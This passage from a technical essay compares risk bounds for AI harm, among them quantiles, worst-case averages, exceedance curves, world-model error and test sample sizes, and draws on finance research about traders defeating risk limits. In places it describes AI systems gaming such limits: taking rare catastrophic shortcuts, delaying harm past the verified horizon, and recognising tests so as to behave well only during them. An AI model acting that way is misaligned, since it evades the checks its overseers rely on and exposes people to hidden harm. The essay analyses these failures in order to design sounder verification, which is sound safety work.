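The simplest way to define it would be to average all runs at or above the quantile, but this goes wrong when many runs have the same total. Policy A's quantile is 0, and every run has at least 0 harm, so this method would average over all runs and give 5,000. Averaging only the runs above the quantile would give 10 million, although those runs are only 0.05% of the total. Křetínský and Meggendorfer (2018), in *Conditional Value-at-Risk for Reachability and Mean Payoff in Markov Decision Processes*, give a definition that counts exactly the stated fraction. Their definition concerns low payoffs. For harm, with v as the 0.999-quantile, it becomes:

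worst-case average = [ sum of c × P(C = c) over all totals c above v + (0.001 − P(C > v)) × v ] / 0.001

The sum covers the runs worse than the quantile. The second term fills the rest of the 0.1% with runs exactly at the quantile. For policy A, this gives (0.0005 × 10,000,000 + 0.0005 × 0) / 0.001 = 5 million.

| Policy | 0.999-quantile | Average over the worst 0.1% of runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
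| A | 0 | 5,000,000 |
| B | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| C | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| D | 900 | 900 |
| E | 0 | 0 |

The two numbers differ only for policy A, which has a large loss beyond the quantile. If A's loss were 10 billion, its worst-case average would rise to 5 billion. The average also rises steadily, without a jump, from 0 to 10 million as A's probability of a loss increases from 0 to 0.001. The two independent agents above have worst-case averages of 6 million each and about 10 million together, so dividing a system into parts can no longer make its harm look smaller.

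The worst-case average depends heavily on the chosen fraction. Over all runs, it equals expected harm, which is 5,000 for policy A. Over the worst 0.05% or any smaller fraction, it is 10 million, A's largest possible loss. Křetínský and Meggendorfer note that looking only at the worst possible run is usually too pessimistic for a random system, because it counts events with probability 0, such as a fair coin never landing heads.

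A limit on the worst-case average still permits some things the people who set it might not want. Once a loss has a probability of 0.001, making it more frequent doesn't change the average over the worst 0.1% of runs, so a policy that loses 900 units in one run out of a thousand scores the same as policy D, which loses 900 every time. Very large losses also remain possible if they are rare enough, because within the worst runs the limit works like a bound on expected harm. A limit of 1,000 over the worst 0.1% allows a loss of 10 million with probability 0.0000001, or a loss of 10 billion with a thousandth of that probability.

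### Computing the worst-case average

Křetínský and Meggendorfer's method finds a policy that meets limits on the expected value, the quantile and the average over the worst outcomes together. It applies to models in which the first target state a run reaches determines the run's value. To use it for cumulative harm, the modeller unfolds the model so that every possible total at step 100 has its own final state.

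The method uses a linear program like the one for expected harm, with an extra variable for each final state. This variable is the amount of the state's probability that falls in the worst 0.1% of runs, and these amounts must add up to 0.001. Final states worse than the quantile count in full, and those exactly at the quantile can count partly.

The program takes the quantile as an input, but the quantile depends on the policy that solving the program produces. Křetínský and Meggendorfer therefore solve the program once for each possible value of the quantile. There are at most as many possible values as final states, so the total time is polynomial in the size of the model, which here is the unfolded model.

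That unfolded model can be very large. For test 3, the verifier could stop counting at 1,000 units, but doing so here would turn policy A's loss of 10 million into 1,000 and its worst-case average into 500. A formula published by Rockafellar and Uryasev in 2000 avoids the problem. For any level v, the worst-case average is at most

v + E[max(C − v, 0)] / 0.001

and it equals this expression for the best choice of v. The E term is the expected harm above v. The verifier has to keep a running total only until a run reaches v, because every later unit simply adds to the excess. From that point on, it can use the ordinary recursion for expected harm.

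For policy A, v = 0 gives 5,000 / 0.001, the exact answer of 5 million, and v = 1,000 gives 5,000,500. If the policy is unknown, the verifier can choose v and compute the largest expected excess over v that any policy could produce. The formula then gives an upper bound for every policy. The bound holds for any v, though a poor choice makes it looser.

The average over the worst outcomes can rise when a system chooses between policies at random. In an example adapted from Křetínský and Meggendorfer, one policy always causes 5 units of harm, and another causes 10 units with probability 0.1 and otherwise none. The average over the worst 20% of runs is 5 for each policy. If the system tosses a coin to choose between them, the average rises to 6.25, because the worst 20% now contains all the runs with 10 units of harm, and the rest of its runs have 5 units. Two policies that each meet a limit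 of 5 can therefore break it when the system chooses between them at random. This could not happen with a limit on expected harm.

If developers set worst-case limits on several kinds of harm at once, the problem becomes NP-hard. Křetínský and Meggendorfer's proof uses the same effect, in which such limits can force a policy to commit to one option instead of mixing them.

### Plans that depend on past losses

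A policy can minimise expected harm without tracking how much harm a run has already caused. The running total matters for a quantile or an average over the worst outcomes. In Haase and Kiefer's quantile example, the policy gambles only when it is about to exceed its budget.

Suppose an accident causes 100 units of harm with probability 0.1. Afterwards, whether or not the accident happened, the system chooses between a careful action, which causes 30 units, and a gamble, which causes 200 units with probability 0.1 and otherwise none. These are the averages over the worst 10% of runs:

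| Plan | Average over the worst 10% of runs |
| --- | --- |
| always careful | 130 |
| always gamble | 210 |
| careful if there was no accident, gamble after one | 120 |
| gamble if there was no accident, careful after one | 193 |

The best plan is to gamble only after an accident. If the system is careful in all other runs, the worst 10% is exactly the runs with an accident. Within that group only the average loss counts, and the gamble's average of 20 units is lower than the careful action's 30. In any other run, a gamble that lost 200 units would put that run in the worst 10%.

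Now suppose an accident has happened and the system recalculates over the worst 10% of what can happen from here. The gamble scores 200 and the careful action 30, so the system abandons its plan and acts carefully. It also acts carefully when there was no accident, so it ends up following the plan "always careful", with an average of 130. Economists call a plan time-inconsistent if its maker will later want to change it.

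Suppose the limit is 125. A developer could prove that the best plan meets it with an average of 120, but deploy a system that recalculates at every step and breaks the limit, even though it uses the same measure of risk every time. The proof must therefore cover either the policy the system will follow, including any recalculation, or every policy it could follow.

### Traders who optimise against a limit

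Finance has more experience with these limits than AI does. In finance, the term for a quantile is "value at risk", and the most common term for an average over the worst outcomes is "expected shortfall". The Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, endorsed expected shortfall in 2012 and 2013. Most research on how traders respond to such limits is mathematical modelling, so it describes what a trader could do, not what real traders have done.

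Basak and Shapiro (2001) studied an ordinary risk-averse trader subject to a limit on value at risk. When such a trader suffers a large loss, the loss is larger than it would have been without the limit. The trader pays for smaller losses in some states of the market by accepting larger losses in the worst states, where the limit does not restrict the size of losses.

*Optimizing S-shaped utility and implications for risk management* (Armstrong and Brigo, 2017) models a trader who cares little about extreme losses. The trader's pain from a loss grows more slowly than the loss itself. If it grows with the square root of the loss, for example, a loss 100 times as large hurts only 10 times as much. Kahneman and Tversky found that people often take more risks when they face losses. Armstrong and Brigo add that such preferences can be rational, since a trader who ruins a bank loses only a job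 and perhaps a reputation.

The trader has a fixed budget and can buy or sell any payoff that depends on the state of the market at the end of the period. Selling a promise to pay out in a market crash brings in money, because other people want insurance against crashes. The model assumes that the price of such insurance, relative to the probability of a payout, rises without limit as the market gets worse. This is true in the Black-Scholes model, the standard model for pricing stock options, unless the stock's expected return equals the risk-free interest rate.

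Under these assumptions, Armstrong and Brigo prove that a limit on expected shortfall has no effect on the highest expected utility the trader can reach. A limit on value at risk is weaker, so it has no effect either. The proof uses a bet that pays a modest gain almost always and a huge loss in a tiny fraction of cases. In the following illustration, the gain is 1,000 and the average loss over the worst 1% of cases must be at most 100:

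| Probability of the disaster | Loss in the disaster | Average loss over the worst 1% | Trader's expected pain (square root) | Average squared loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.0001 | 109,000 | 100 | 0.033 | 1.2 million |
| 0.00001 | 1,099,000 | 100 | 0.010 | 12 million |
| 0.000001 | 10,999,000 | 100 | 0.003 | 121 million |

All three bets meet the limit. In the first, only one in a hundred of the worst 1% of cases is a disaster, and the other 99 are gains of 1,000 that offset most of the loss. As the disaster becomes rarer and larger, the trader minds it less, while the insurance brings in more money per unit of expected loss. If the disaster is rare enough, the trader can make a gain of any size and still meet the limit.

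The last column suggests a solution. Armstrong and Brigo replace the limit on expected shortfall with a limit on a concave utility, a score that each further unit of loss lowers by more than the one before. In their example, the score penalizes the loss raised to a power above 1, such as its square. They prove that if a series of bets makes the trader's expected utility grow without bound, the expected score worsens without bound, so any finite limit on it rules these bets out. The result requires that insurance prices aren't too extreme on average, which is always true in the Black-Scholes model, and it holds even if the power is barely above 1.

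Armstrong and Brigo acknowledge that real markets don't offer every possible payoff in unlimited amounts, and they expect "infinitely bad" outcomes to be only very bad in practice. They argue that a risk manager who relies on an expected shortfall limit should explain which features of real markets make it effective.

*The ineffectiveness of coherent risk measures* (Armstrong and Brigo, 2020) examines more realistic markets. When measured risk scales with the size of a position, a trader who finds a bet that costs nothing, has a measured risk of zero or less, and sometimes makes a gain can multiply it by a thousand, and its measured risk will still be at most zero. The paper proves that limits on this kind of risk measure, including expected shortfall, fail to restrain a trader who ignores the size of losses if and only if the market contains such a bet.

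Whether a bet can beat an expected shortfall limit depends on the market. If asset returns follow a normal distribution, beating a 1% limit would require an excess return of more than 2.665 times the volatility, which Armstrong and Brigo consider unrealistic over a year or less. They also examined prices of options on the S&P 500 share index for five days in February 2014. With a probability model fitted to option prices, such a bet existed every day, even for limits on the worst 0.01% of outcomes. With a model based on past returns, the smallest fraction of worst outcomes for which they found such a bet varied from less than 0.01% to 0.39%, partly because of simulation error. So the same limit could be effective under one model and useless under the other.

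### Applying the limit again and again

In the results so far, the limit applies once, to the trader's wealth at the end of the period, but banks usually check risk at least daily. Armstrong, Brigo and Tse (2020), in *The Importance of Dynamic Risk Constraints for Limited Liability Operators*, model a risk manager who continuously estimates the risk over a short window ahead, assuming the trader's position doesn't change, and requires the estimate to stay below a limit. They point out that with a single limit at the end, the trader may later want to change plans, so predicting the trader's behaviour requires an assumption about whether the trader can commit to a plan.

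Repeated limits do restrain the trader if they are strict enough for the asset's ratio of excess return to volatility. Such limits cap how much the trader can invest in the asset at any moment, so the trader cannot build up a position with a tiny chance of an enormous loss. If interest rates are close to zero, a 1% expected shortfall limit with a one-year window caps the position only if the asset's yearly excess return is less than 2.665 times its volatility. With a window of one trading day, the multiple is about 42, so the limit works for practically any asset.

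This result holds for a trader who can only buy and sell the asset itself. Armstrong and colleagues argue that the limit fails again if the trader can also trade options, because the trader can keep replacing one risky option with another. Each option meets the limit when the risk manager checks it, but together they can give the trader as much utility as the trader wants.

### From traders to AI systems

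An AI system can resemble the trader with little to lose. If training ends when a catastrophe happens, the system loses only the reward it would have earned afterwards, however many people the catastrophe would have harmed. Training can then favour policies that gain a little in most runs and cause a disaster in a few, such as skipping safety checks to save time.

A quantile limit doesn't protect against this. Any policy whose disasters have a total probability of at most 0.001 can pass test 4, however large the disasters are, and the system can find such a policy without a financial market.

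The analogy is weaker for a worst-case average. The trader's bets work because gains offset losses within the worst 1% of cases, but in the running example harm is never negative, and success at the task doesn't reduce it. A limit of 100 over the worst 1% therefore caps the harm from a disaster with probability 0.0001 at 10,000 units, compared with 109,000 for the trader, and caps the expected harm from all such disasters at 1 unit. Offsetting becomes possible again if harmless behaviour earns negative costs, as it does in Safe RLHF, so a developer who wants to limit a worst-case average should first set negative costs to zero.

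The trader also relies on a market that pays more and more for accepting rarer and larger disasters. A world model may contain nothing similar. Whether it does depends on how much better the system can do its task by accepting a small risk, which engineers would have to examine for each system.

Repeated checks probably help most with systems that can take only a fixed set of small actions, like the trader who can only buy and sell shares. An agent that can write programs or sign contracts is more like the trader with options, because it can arrange harm that occurs after the current window. To catch this, the verifier's model would have to include everything the agent has set in motion, not just its next few actions.

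A limit on a concave utility carries over most directly, since it requires only a cost that grows faster than harm. If the cost is the square of cumulative harm, the average cost is 50 billion for policy A and 4,000 for policy B. A limit of 1,000 on this average would allow a loss of 1,000 units with probability at most 0.001, and a loss of 10 million with probability at most 0.00000000001. Each tenfold increase in the loss lowers the maximum allowed probability by a factor of 100, compared with a factor of 10 under a limit on expected harm. Someone would still have to decide whether the square is the right power.

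## What satisfying one bound guarantees about the others

Every bound so far accepts some policy that another bound rejects. The table shows which of the five policies in the running example each bound accepts. The last column adds a fifth test, which requires the average over the worst 0.1% of runs to be below 1,000.

| Policy | Test 1: harm state | Test 2: expected harm | Test 3: harm budget | Test 4: quantile | Average over the worst 0.1% below 1,000 |
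| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | pass | fail | pass | pass | fail |
| B | fail | pass | fail | fail | fail |
| C | pass | fail | fail | fail | fail |
| D | pass | fail | pass | pass | pass |
| E | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |

Policy A passes tests 1, 3 and 4 because its loss is rare enough and those tests don't depend on its size. Policy B passes test 2 with an average of 4 but only just fails the last test, with a worst-case average of exactly 1,000. Policy C's losses are each too small to count as a harm state. Policy D exceeds the limit in test 2 by a factor of 180 but passes every other test. Policy E's loss comes one step too late to count in any of the tests.

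### From the average down to the harm state

Some of these verdicts follow from others. Let p be the allowed probability (here 0.001) and c the harm level (here 1,000), and suppose harm is never negative. Then each statement below implies the next.

1. Expected harm is below p × c.
2. The average over the worst fraction p of runs is below c. Those runs contribute p times their own average to expected harm, and the other runs contribute at least 0, so the worst-case average is at most expected harm divided by p.
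3. The (1 − p)-quantile is below c. Every run in the worst fraction has at least as much harm as the quantile, so their average cannot be lower than the quantile.
4. Cumulative harm reaches c with probability at most p. For harm in whole units, this is equivalent to statement 3, as tests 3 and 4 showed.
5. A run enters a harm state with probability at most p. One event of c units or more is enough to bring the total to c.

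Statements 3 and 4 are equivalent, but none of the other implications holds in reverse. Policy D satisfies statement 2, but its expected harm is 900 and statement 1 requires less than 1. Policy A satisfies 3 and 4 but has a worst-case average of 5 million. Policy C satisfies 5 but is certain to violate 4.

Two of the steps require the assumption that harm is never negative. If 99.9% of runs earn a credit of 10 units and the rest cause 9,000 units of harm, expected harm is −0.99 but the worst-case average is 9,000, so the step from 1 to 2 fails. The step from 4 to 5 also fails, because a run could have an accident that causes 1,000 units of harm, earn 600 back and finish with a total of 400. Credits like these let unsafe answers go unnoticed in Safe RLHF's average.

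The word "below" in statement 2 also matters. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) gives the usual form of the result, that a limit on the worst-case average guarantees a limit on the probability of exceeding the budget. Policy B reaches 1,000 units with probability 0.004 but never exceeds it. If the last test accepted a worst-case average of exactly 1,000, policy B would pass it, yet its probability of reaching 1,000 would be four times the limit in test 3.

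### Markov's inequality and the cost of a strict average

Markov's inequality is a shortcut from the first statement to the fourth:

P(C ≥ c) ≤ E[C] / c

Replacing the harm in every run that reaches c with exactly c, and the harm in every other run with 0, cannot raise the average. The new average is c × P(C ≥ c), so the original average is at least that large.

The limit of 5 in test 2 therefore allows policy B. To guarantee test 3 with a limit on expected harm, a developer has to lower that limit to 1, because a policy that loses 1,000 units with a probability slightly above 0.001 has an expected harm slightly above 1 and fails test 3. If the worst-case average also has to be below 1,000, expected harm has to be strictly below 1.

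An expected-harm limit of 1 unit forbids almost all everyday harm. A warehouse robot that damages a one-unit parcel every 50 steps has an expected harm of 2 units over 100 steps, so it fails, although it has practically no chance of losing 1,000 units. If a regulator lowered the allowed probability of a 1,000-unit loss to 0.000001, the limit would fall to 0.001 units, and the robot could damage at most one parcel per 100,000 steps on average.

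A less wasteful method applies Markov's inequality only to the harm above some level v. Cumulative harm reaches 1,000 exactly when the excess over v reaches 1,000 − v, so the probability is at most E[max(C − v, 0)] / (1,000 − v). Requiring this to be at most 0.001 and rearranging gives:

v + E[max(C − v, 0)] / 0.001 ≤ 1,000

The left side is Rockafellar and Uryasev's expression, and its minimum over v is the worst-case average. Limiting the worst-case average therefore means using Markov's inequality with the best choice of v, and the plain inequality uses v = 0. Setting v = 900 allows a system up to 0.1 units of expected harm beyond 900. Policy D passes because its harm never exceeds 900.

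*Data-driven Decision Making with Probabilistic Guarantees (Part 1)* (2019) describes a family of such stand-ins for a probability limit, which Nemirovski and Shapiro set out in 2006. Each replaces the probability with a convex function that is easier to optimise, and meeting the new limit guarantees meeting the original one. The worst-case average is the least conservative member of the family. *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria* (2015) develops learning algorithms for a limit on the worst-case average, then adapts them to a limit on a probability.

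### From a probability back to an average

Conversely, a limit on a probability barely constrains expected harm unless total harm has a maximum. If a policy passes test 3, at least 99.9% of its runs lose at most 999 units. The rest can lose anything up to M, the largest total possible in the world model. Expected harm is therefore at most about c + pM.

If the largest possible loss, M, is 10 million units, test 3 guarantees only that the average loss is at most about 11,000 units, which is 2,200 times the limit in test 2. If M is 8 billion, roughly one unit for every person alive, the bound is about 8 million. If the model has no largest loss, test 3 guarantees nothing about the average. M must also be the largest loss for a whole run. If each of the 100 steps can bring an event that causes a loss of 10 million, M is 1 billion and the bound rises to about 1 million units.

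Limits at several harm levels do much better, because expected harm is the area under the exceedance curve. For harm in whole units:

E[C] = P(C ≥ 1) + P(C ≥ 2) + … + P(C ≥ M)

A run whose total is 3 is counted once in each of the first three terms, so it contributes 3. For policy B, the first 1,000 terms are 0.004 and the rest are 0, so the sum is 4.

If a developer requires that the probability of reaching c be at most 1/c at every level c, which is test 3 when c = 1,000, then expected harm is at most 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/M. This sum is approximately the natural logarithm of M plus 0.58. For M = 8 billion, it limits expected harm to about 23.4 units, compared with 8 million when the only limit is at 1,000. The ceiling M now has little effect, because each tenfold increase in it adds only about 2.3 units. If the modellers set M a thousand times too low, the true limit is only about 7 units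 higher.

Conversely, by Markov's inequality, expected harm of at most 1 keeps the exceedance curve at or below 1/c at every level c. A curve that meets this limit at every level keeps expected harm at or below 24, even when the largest possible loss is the world's population.

Only policy E in the example complies with the capped curve. Policy A exceeds it 5,000-fold at 10 million, policy B fourfold at 1,000, and policy D 900-fold at 900. However, complying with the capped curve does not guarantee passing the last test. If a curve follows 1/c up to 10 million, the average over the worst 0.1% of runs is about 10,200 units, because those runs include losses of every size between 1,000 and 10 million.

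The next table shows the worst results still possible when a policy meets a single bound and no run can lose more than 10 million units in total.

| Bound that the policy meets | Probability of a harm state | Probability of reaching 1,000 | Average over the worst 0.1% | Expected harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| expected harm below 1 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 1,000 | 1 |
| expected harm at most 5 (test 2) | 0.005 | 0.005 | 5,000 | 5 |
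| worst-case average below 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| exceedance curve under 1/c | 0.001 | 0.001 | 10,200 | 17 |
| test 3 or test 4 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 10,000,000 | 11,000 |
| test 1 | 0.001 | 1 | 10,000,000 | 110,000 |

Test 1 guarantees the least about the other bounds, because 100 losses of 999 units add up to 99,900 units without producing a harm state. A bound on the worst-case average gives a modest guarantee about expected harm, since the average over all runs can't exceed the average over the worst runs.

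### A probability is the average of a cost of 1

A probability threshold is a special case of an expected-cost bound. Suppose the modeller assigns a cost of 1 the first time a run enters a harm state, and no other cost. Each run's total is then 1 if it reaches harm and 0 if it doesn't, so the average total is the probability of harm. Test 1 is therefore an expected-cost bound with a limit of 0.001, and engineers can use linear programs and Lagrange multipliers for it as they do for test 2.

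*Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints* (2011) proves this equality for runs without a fixed horizon. Its construction assigns the cost when a run leaves the error state for an absorbing state, so that the run incurs it only once. With a horizon of 100 steps, a run that entered the error state at step 100 would end before incurring the cost. Assigning the cost on entry to the error state avoids this problem.

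Discounting also makes the expected cost differ from the probability of failure. In *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026) write that the expected cost is only "essentially" the probability of failure, because their formula includes a discount factor. With a factor of 0.99, harm at step 100 counts as about 0.37 instead of 1, so a limit of 0.001 on expected cost would accept a policy that causes harm at that step with probability 0.0027.

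Test 3 fits the same pattern if the cost of 1 is incurred when cumulative harm first reaches 1,000. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* points out that a problem with a limit on the probability of exceeding a budget can, in principle, be written as an ordinary constrained decision process with this kind of cost.

### Counting every unsafe step

Learning algorithms often add 1 to the cost for every step in an unsafe state, instead of adding it only once. In 2026, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues worked out in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* when a limit on this cumulative cost guarantees a limit on the probability of entering an unsafe state. They trained controllers for a humanoid robot and a small drone, and wanted, for example, to keep the probability of a collision during an episode below a set value.

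Let δ be the allowed probability of visiting any unsafe state in a run of T + 1 states. Suppose each unsafe state has a cost of 1 − δ/(T + 1), each safe state has a cost of −δ/(T + 1), and the average total cost over runs must be at most 0. This constraint holds exactly when the average number of unsafe states per run is at most δ. The probability of visiting at least one unsafe state cannot exceed that average, so it is also at most δ.

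The credits have little effect here because they are small. With δ = 0.001, the credits from a flawless run total 0.001, so it takes about a thousand flawless runs to offset one unsafe state.

The guarantee is exact only without discounting, a case that other researchers had already proved. Mestres and colleagues extended it to discounting because a discount factor below 1 worked better in their experiments. With T = 100, the guaranteed upper bound on the probability rises from 0.001 to about 0.0017 with a factor of 0.99, but only to about 0.00105 with a factor of 0.999. A developer can restore the 0.001 bound by reducing the allowance for each state. Mestres and colleagues also raised the cost of safe states close to the unsafe ones, so that the robot learned to stay farther from the unsafe states. The guarantee still holds because this change can only make the constraint stricter.

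Keeping the average number of unsafe steps per run at or below 0.001 guarantees that a policy passes test 1, but passing test 1 doesn't guarantee an average that low. A policy that passes can average up to 0.1 unsafe steps over a 100-step run, 100 times the stricter limit, if 0.1% of runs are unsafe throughout. Keeping the average within this looser limit is necessary for safety but not sufficient, as *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (2019) notes. For example, a policy with one unsafe step in every tenth run also averages 0.1, but it fails test 1 by a factor of 100. An average between 0.001 and 0.1 therefore doesn't determine whether a policy passes test 1.

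A developer who uses the stricter limit gives up some performance, because it rules out policies that are safe enough. Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2023), in *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, prove that the loss of reward is at most about λ × δ, where λ is the rate at which reward would rise if the required share of safe steps were slightly lower. If λ is 200, for example, the developer loses at most 0.2 units of reward at δ = 0.001. However, λ depends on δ and is high when safety is hard to achieve, so the guarantee is weakest for the most difficult tasks. The proof also assumes that the system can represent every possible policy. The developer can instead train on the probability directly, using gradients that the paper derives.

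### Harm after the last step

Even a limit that holds in every run does not rule out policy E. Wachi, Hashimoto and colleagues (2023) study such limits in *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*. Their example is Mars rovers, which NASA's engineers want to be safe with high probability at least, so a good average is not enough. They convert a budget for total harm into a check at every step that the next action's harm will not exceed the remaining budget. With a budget of 999 units, such a check would stop policy C at step 67, when 9 units were left. Policy E would finish step 100 without using any of its budget.

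A precaution often takes time or money now and prevents harm later, so training under a fixed horizon favours skipping it. A plant controller might put off maintenance until after step 100. A laboratory system might save time at step 95 by shipping a reagent without testing it for contamination, and people might fall ill at step 120. A horizon of 200 steps would catch both, but the same problem would arise at step 201. If the developer verifies the system again at step 100, as Dalrymple and colleagues suggest, the new proof will fail, but the system will already have shipped the reagent.

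To account for harm after step T, the verifier can add a condition on the state in which the system ends at that step. In the recursions for tests 1 and 2, the verifier starts with m(0, s) = 0 for every state that is not a harm state and e(0, s) = 0 for every state, and so assumes that no harm occurs after step T. It can replace the zeros in m with the probability of harm, and those in e with the expected harm, if a specified fallback, such as a shutdown procedure, took over in state s. For tests 3 and 4, it continues the running total while the fallback operates.

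The six-line model shows the effect with a one-step horizon. Every run goes from "start" to "working", so the probability of reaching "failed" is 0. If the fallback is to use the safe procedure from then on, the end value of "working" is 0 and the bound stays at 0. If only the risky procedure is available, the end value and the bound are both 0.5.

This differs from a longer horizon because the AI system makes no choices after step T, so the verifier has to model only the fallback. The verifier still has to stop after some number of steps, and if it stops after 50, harm can be delayed until the 51st. The check covers all later harm only if the fallback brings the system to a state where it can remain indefinitely without causing harm, such as a plant that has cooled down with no orders outstanding.

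Whether policy E fails the new condition depends on why its loss comes at step 101. If the system would take a harmful action at that step, a shutdown at step 100 prevents the loss, and the policy should pass as long as the shutdown happens. If the loss is already unavoidable at step 100, no fallback helps, so the end value for test 1 is 1 and policy E fails.

Researchers in safe reinforcement learning have used similar conditions for other purposes. A step-by-step budget check can leave a system with no permissible action, such as when every action costs 0.5 and the remaining budget is 0.1. Wachi, Hashimoto and colleagues therefore assume an emergency stop that returns the system to its initial state from anywhere. Where a stop would need expensive human help, they suggest that the system learn a policy for returning on its own. An earlier algorithm by Moldovan and Abbeel, mentioned in the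 survey by Wachi and colleagues, requires an agent to guarantee that it can return to its safe starting state.

A developer could impose the same requirement at step T. In a simulator, an emergency stop always works because the engineers can restart the program, but for a deployed system the developer would have to prove that such a stop exists. In the laboratory example, the model would need to include a procedure for recalling the reagent and the probability that the recall comes too late.

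## How errors in the world model and scarce data affect each bound

The comparisons between bounds so far assume that the world model is exactly right. In practice it will sometimes be wrong, and the same small error can ruin one bound while barely changing another.

### One wrong step in a million

Dalrymple and colleagues allow for error by assuming that the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. A run of T steps then goes as the model describes with probability at least (1 − ε)^T, so a specification proved in the model holds in the real world with at least that probability. With ε = 0.000001 and T = 100, this is about 0.9999, and the proof gives no guarantee for the remaining 0.0001.

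Take a policy that causes no harm at all in the model, and suppose that no run can lose more than M = 10 million units. These are the worst values that the error allows:

| Quantity | In the model | Worst case in reality | Limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| probability of a harm state (test 1) | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.001 |
| expected harm (test 2) | 0 | 1,000 | 5 |
| probability of reaching 1,000 (test 3) | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.001 |
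| 0.999-quantile (test 4) | 0 | 0 | below 1,000 |
| average over the worst 0.1% | 0 | 1,000,000 | below 1,000 |

Expected harm can rise by 0.0001 × M, which is 200 times the limit in test 2. The worst-case average can rise by 0.1 × M, because runs where the model is wrong can make up a tenth of the worst 0.1% of runs.

The quantile doesn't change in this example, but if a policy loses 10 million with probability 0.00095 in the model, the error could raise its quantile from 0 to 10 million.

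A developer can protect the probability and quantile tests with a small margin. Lowering the limit in test 1 from 0.001 to 0.0009 is enough, and for test 4 the verifier can compute the 0.9991-quantile instead of the 0.999-quantile. No margin is enough for test 2, because even a policy with zero harm in the model may fail, so the developer needs a lower M or a better model. For a policy that is harmless in the model, test 1 allows an ε of about 0.00001, while test 2 requires 0.000000005, which is 2,000 times smaller. The limit on the worst-case average requires an ε five times smaller again.

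Errors in the world model affect an exceedance curve mainly at high levels of harm. If the developer requires the probability of reaching c to be at most 1/c, the cap at 10,000 units is 0.0001, and the model's error in that probability can be as large as the cap. Beyond that level, a proof that the modeled curve stays under the cap does not show that the real one does.

A longer horizon makes these problems worse. Over 10,000 steps, a per-step ε of one in a million leaves a probability of about 0.01 uncovered, ten times the limit in test 1.

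A slightly wrong number in the world model can change a test's result, as a rare, complete breakdown can. The earlier system, with a 0.00001 chance of harm at each step, passed test 1 by half a millionth. If the true chance is 0.000011, the probability of harm over 100 steps is about 0.0011 and the system fails.

Optimisation can make ε much larger than a developer's estimate. Suppose the model's only error is that it predicts no harm from a shortcut that causes a large loss. A developer who compares the model with ordinary operation might almost never see the shortcut and would estimate a tiny ε. But if the shortcut saves time, a policy trained in that model will take it in every run. The estimate of ε therefore has to hold for the policy the system will follow or, if that policy is unknown, for every action available to the system.

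### How many clean runs a developer needs

Without a world model, a developer can run the system many times and count the failures. If each run causes harm with probability p, the probability that n independent runs all avoid harm is (1 − p)^n, which is about 0.05 when p = 3/n. After n runs without harm, the developer can therefore say with 95% confidence that p is at most about 3/n.

| Requirement | Clean runs needed |
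| --- | --- |
| probability of harm at most 0.001 | 3,000 |
| probability of harm at most 0.000001 | 3 million |
| expected harm at most 5, largest loss 10 million | 6 million |
| average over the worst 0.1% at most 1,000, largest loss 10 million | 30 million |
| expected harm at most 5, no largest loss | no number is enough |

The first row covers tests 1, 3 and 4. A clean run never enters a harm state in test 1, and keeps its total below 1,000 in tests 3 and 4. The rows about averages assume runs with no harm at all. After n of these, a loss of M could still have a probability of 3/n, so the developer can only conclude that expected harm is at most 3M/n.

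If losses have no maximum, no number of loss-free runs can establish that expected harm is below a limit. For any large n, a policy that loses 10n units with probability 1/n on each run has an expected harm of 10 units per run, twice a limit of 5, yet it gets through n runs without a loss about 37% of the time.

If each step takes a minute, one copy of the system needs about seven months to complete 3,000 runs of 100 steps, and a thousand copies need about five hours. A thousand copies would need more than a year to complete six million such runs.

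These are minimum numbers. A system whose true probability of harm is 0.0005, half the limit in test 1, has only a 22% chance of completing 3,000 runs without harm. If one run causes harm, the developer needs about 4,700 runs in total to support the same claim. Dalrymple and colleagues write that if an autonomous car drives a million miles without an intervention, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. "Probably" means about 63% confidence. At 95% confidence, the same record shows only that the failure rate is below one in about 330,000 miles.

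They add that even this inference assumes conditions stay the same, which would not hold if, for example, human drivers became more aggressive around autonomous cars after getting used to them. Testing also can't easily rule out that a system recognises tests and behaves well only during them.

A world model doesn't necessarily reduce the amount of testing. If engineers' only evidence of the model's reliability comes from comparing its predictions with what happened, then even if they notice every error, they need 600 million steps without one to show that ε is at most 0.000000005, as test 2 requires. That is 6 million runs of 100 steps, the same number as before. The model reduces testing only if engineers have other grounds for trusting it, such as well-established physics, or can reuse the comparisons for many policies.

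Breaking the system into parts can reduce the testing needed by much more. Dalrymple and colleagues point to fault trees, a standard safety engineering method that combines the failure rates of components. If harm requires two independent safeguards to fail, each with probability at most 0.001, the combined probability is at most 0.000001. Engineers could support this with about 3,000 tests of each safeguard without a failure, although two claims at 95% confidence give only about 90% confidence in both. This bound holds only if the safeguards fail independently. If one failure in ten has a cause that disables both, the combined probability is about 0.0001, a hundred times higher, and testing each safeguard separately would not reveal the shared cause.

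### Estimating rare outputs of language models

Several groups have looked for ways to estimate the probability of a rare output with far fewer samples than direct testing needs. Wu and Hilton (2024) studied a simple version of the problem in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They fed random text to three small language models and asked how often the model's top choice for the next token (a word or part of a word) would be a given token. They picked tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, and found the true values by running about 4.3 billion samples per input type and model. Each estimation method was then limited to the computation needed for 65,536 samples, too few for most of these tokens to appear even once in direct sampling.

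One group of methods uses importance sampling. These methods sample from a different distribution in which the rare event is common, then weight each sample by how much less likely it was under the original distribution. An input that is 1,000 times as likely in the new distribution counts as a thousandth of a sample. The other group uses the model's activations, the internal numbers from which it computes its output. The better method in this group splits each activation into two parts and combines every first part with every second part, as though the parts were independent, which turns 65,536 samples into 4.3 billion artificial ones.

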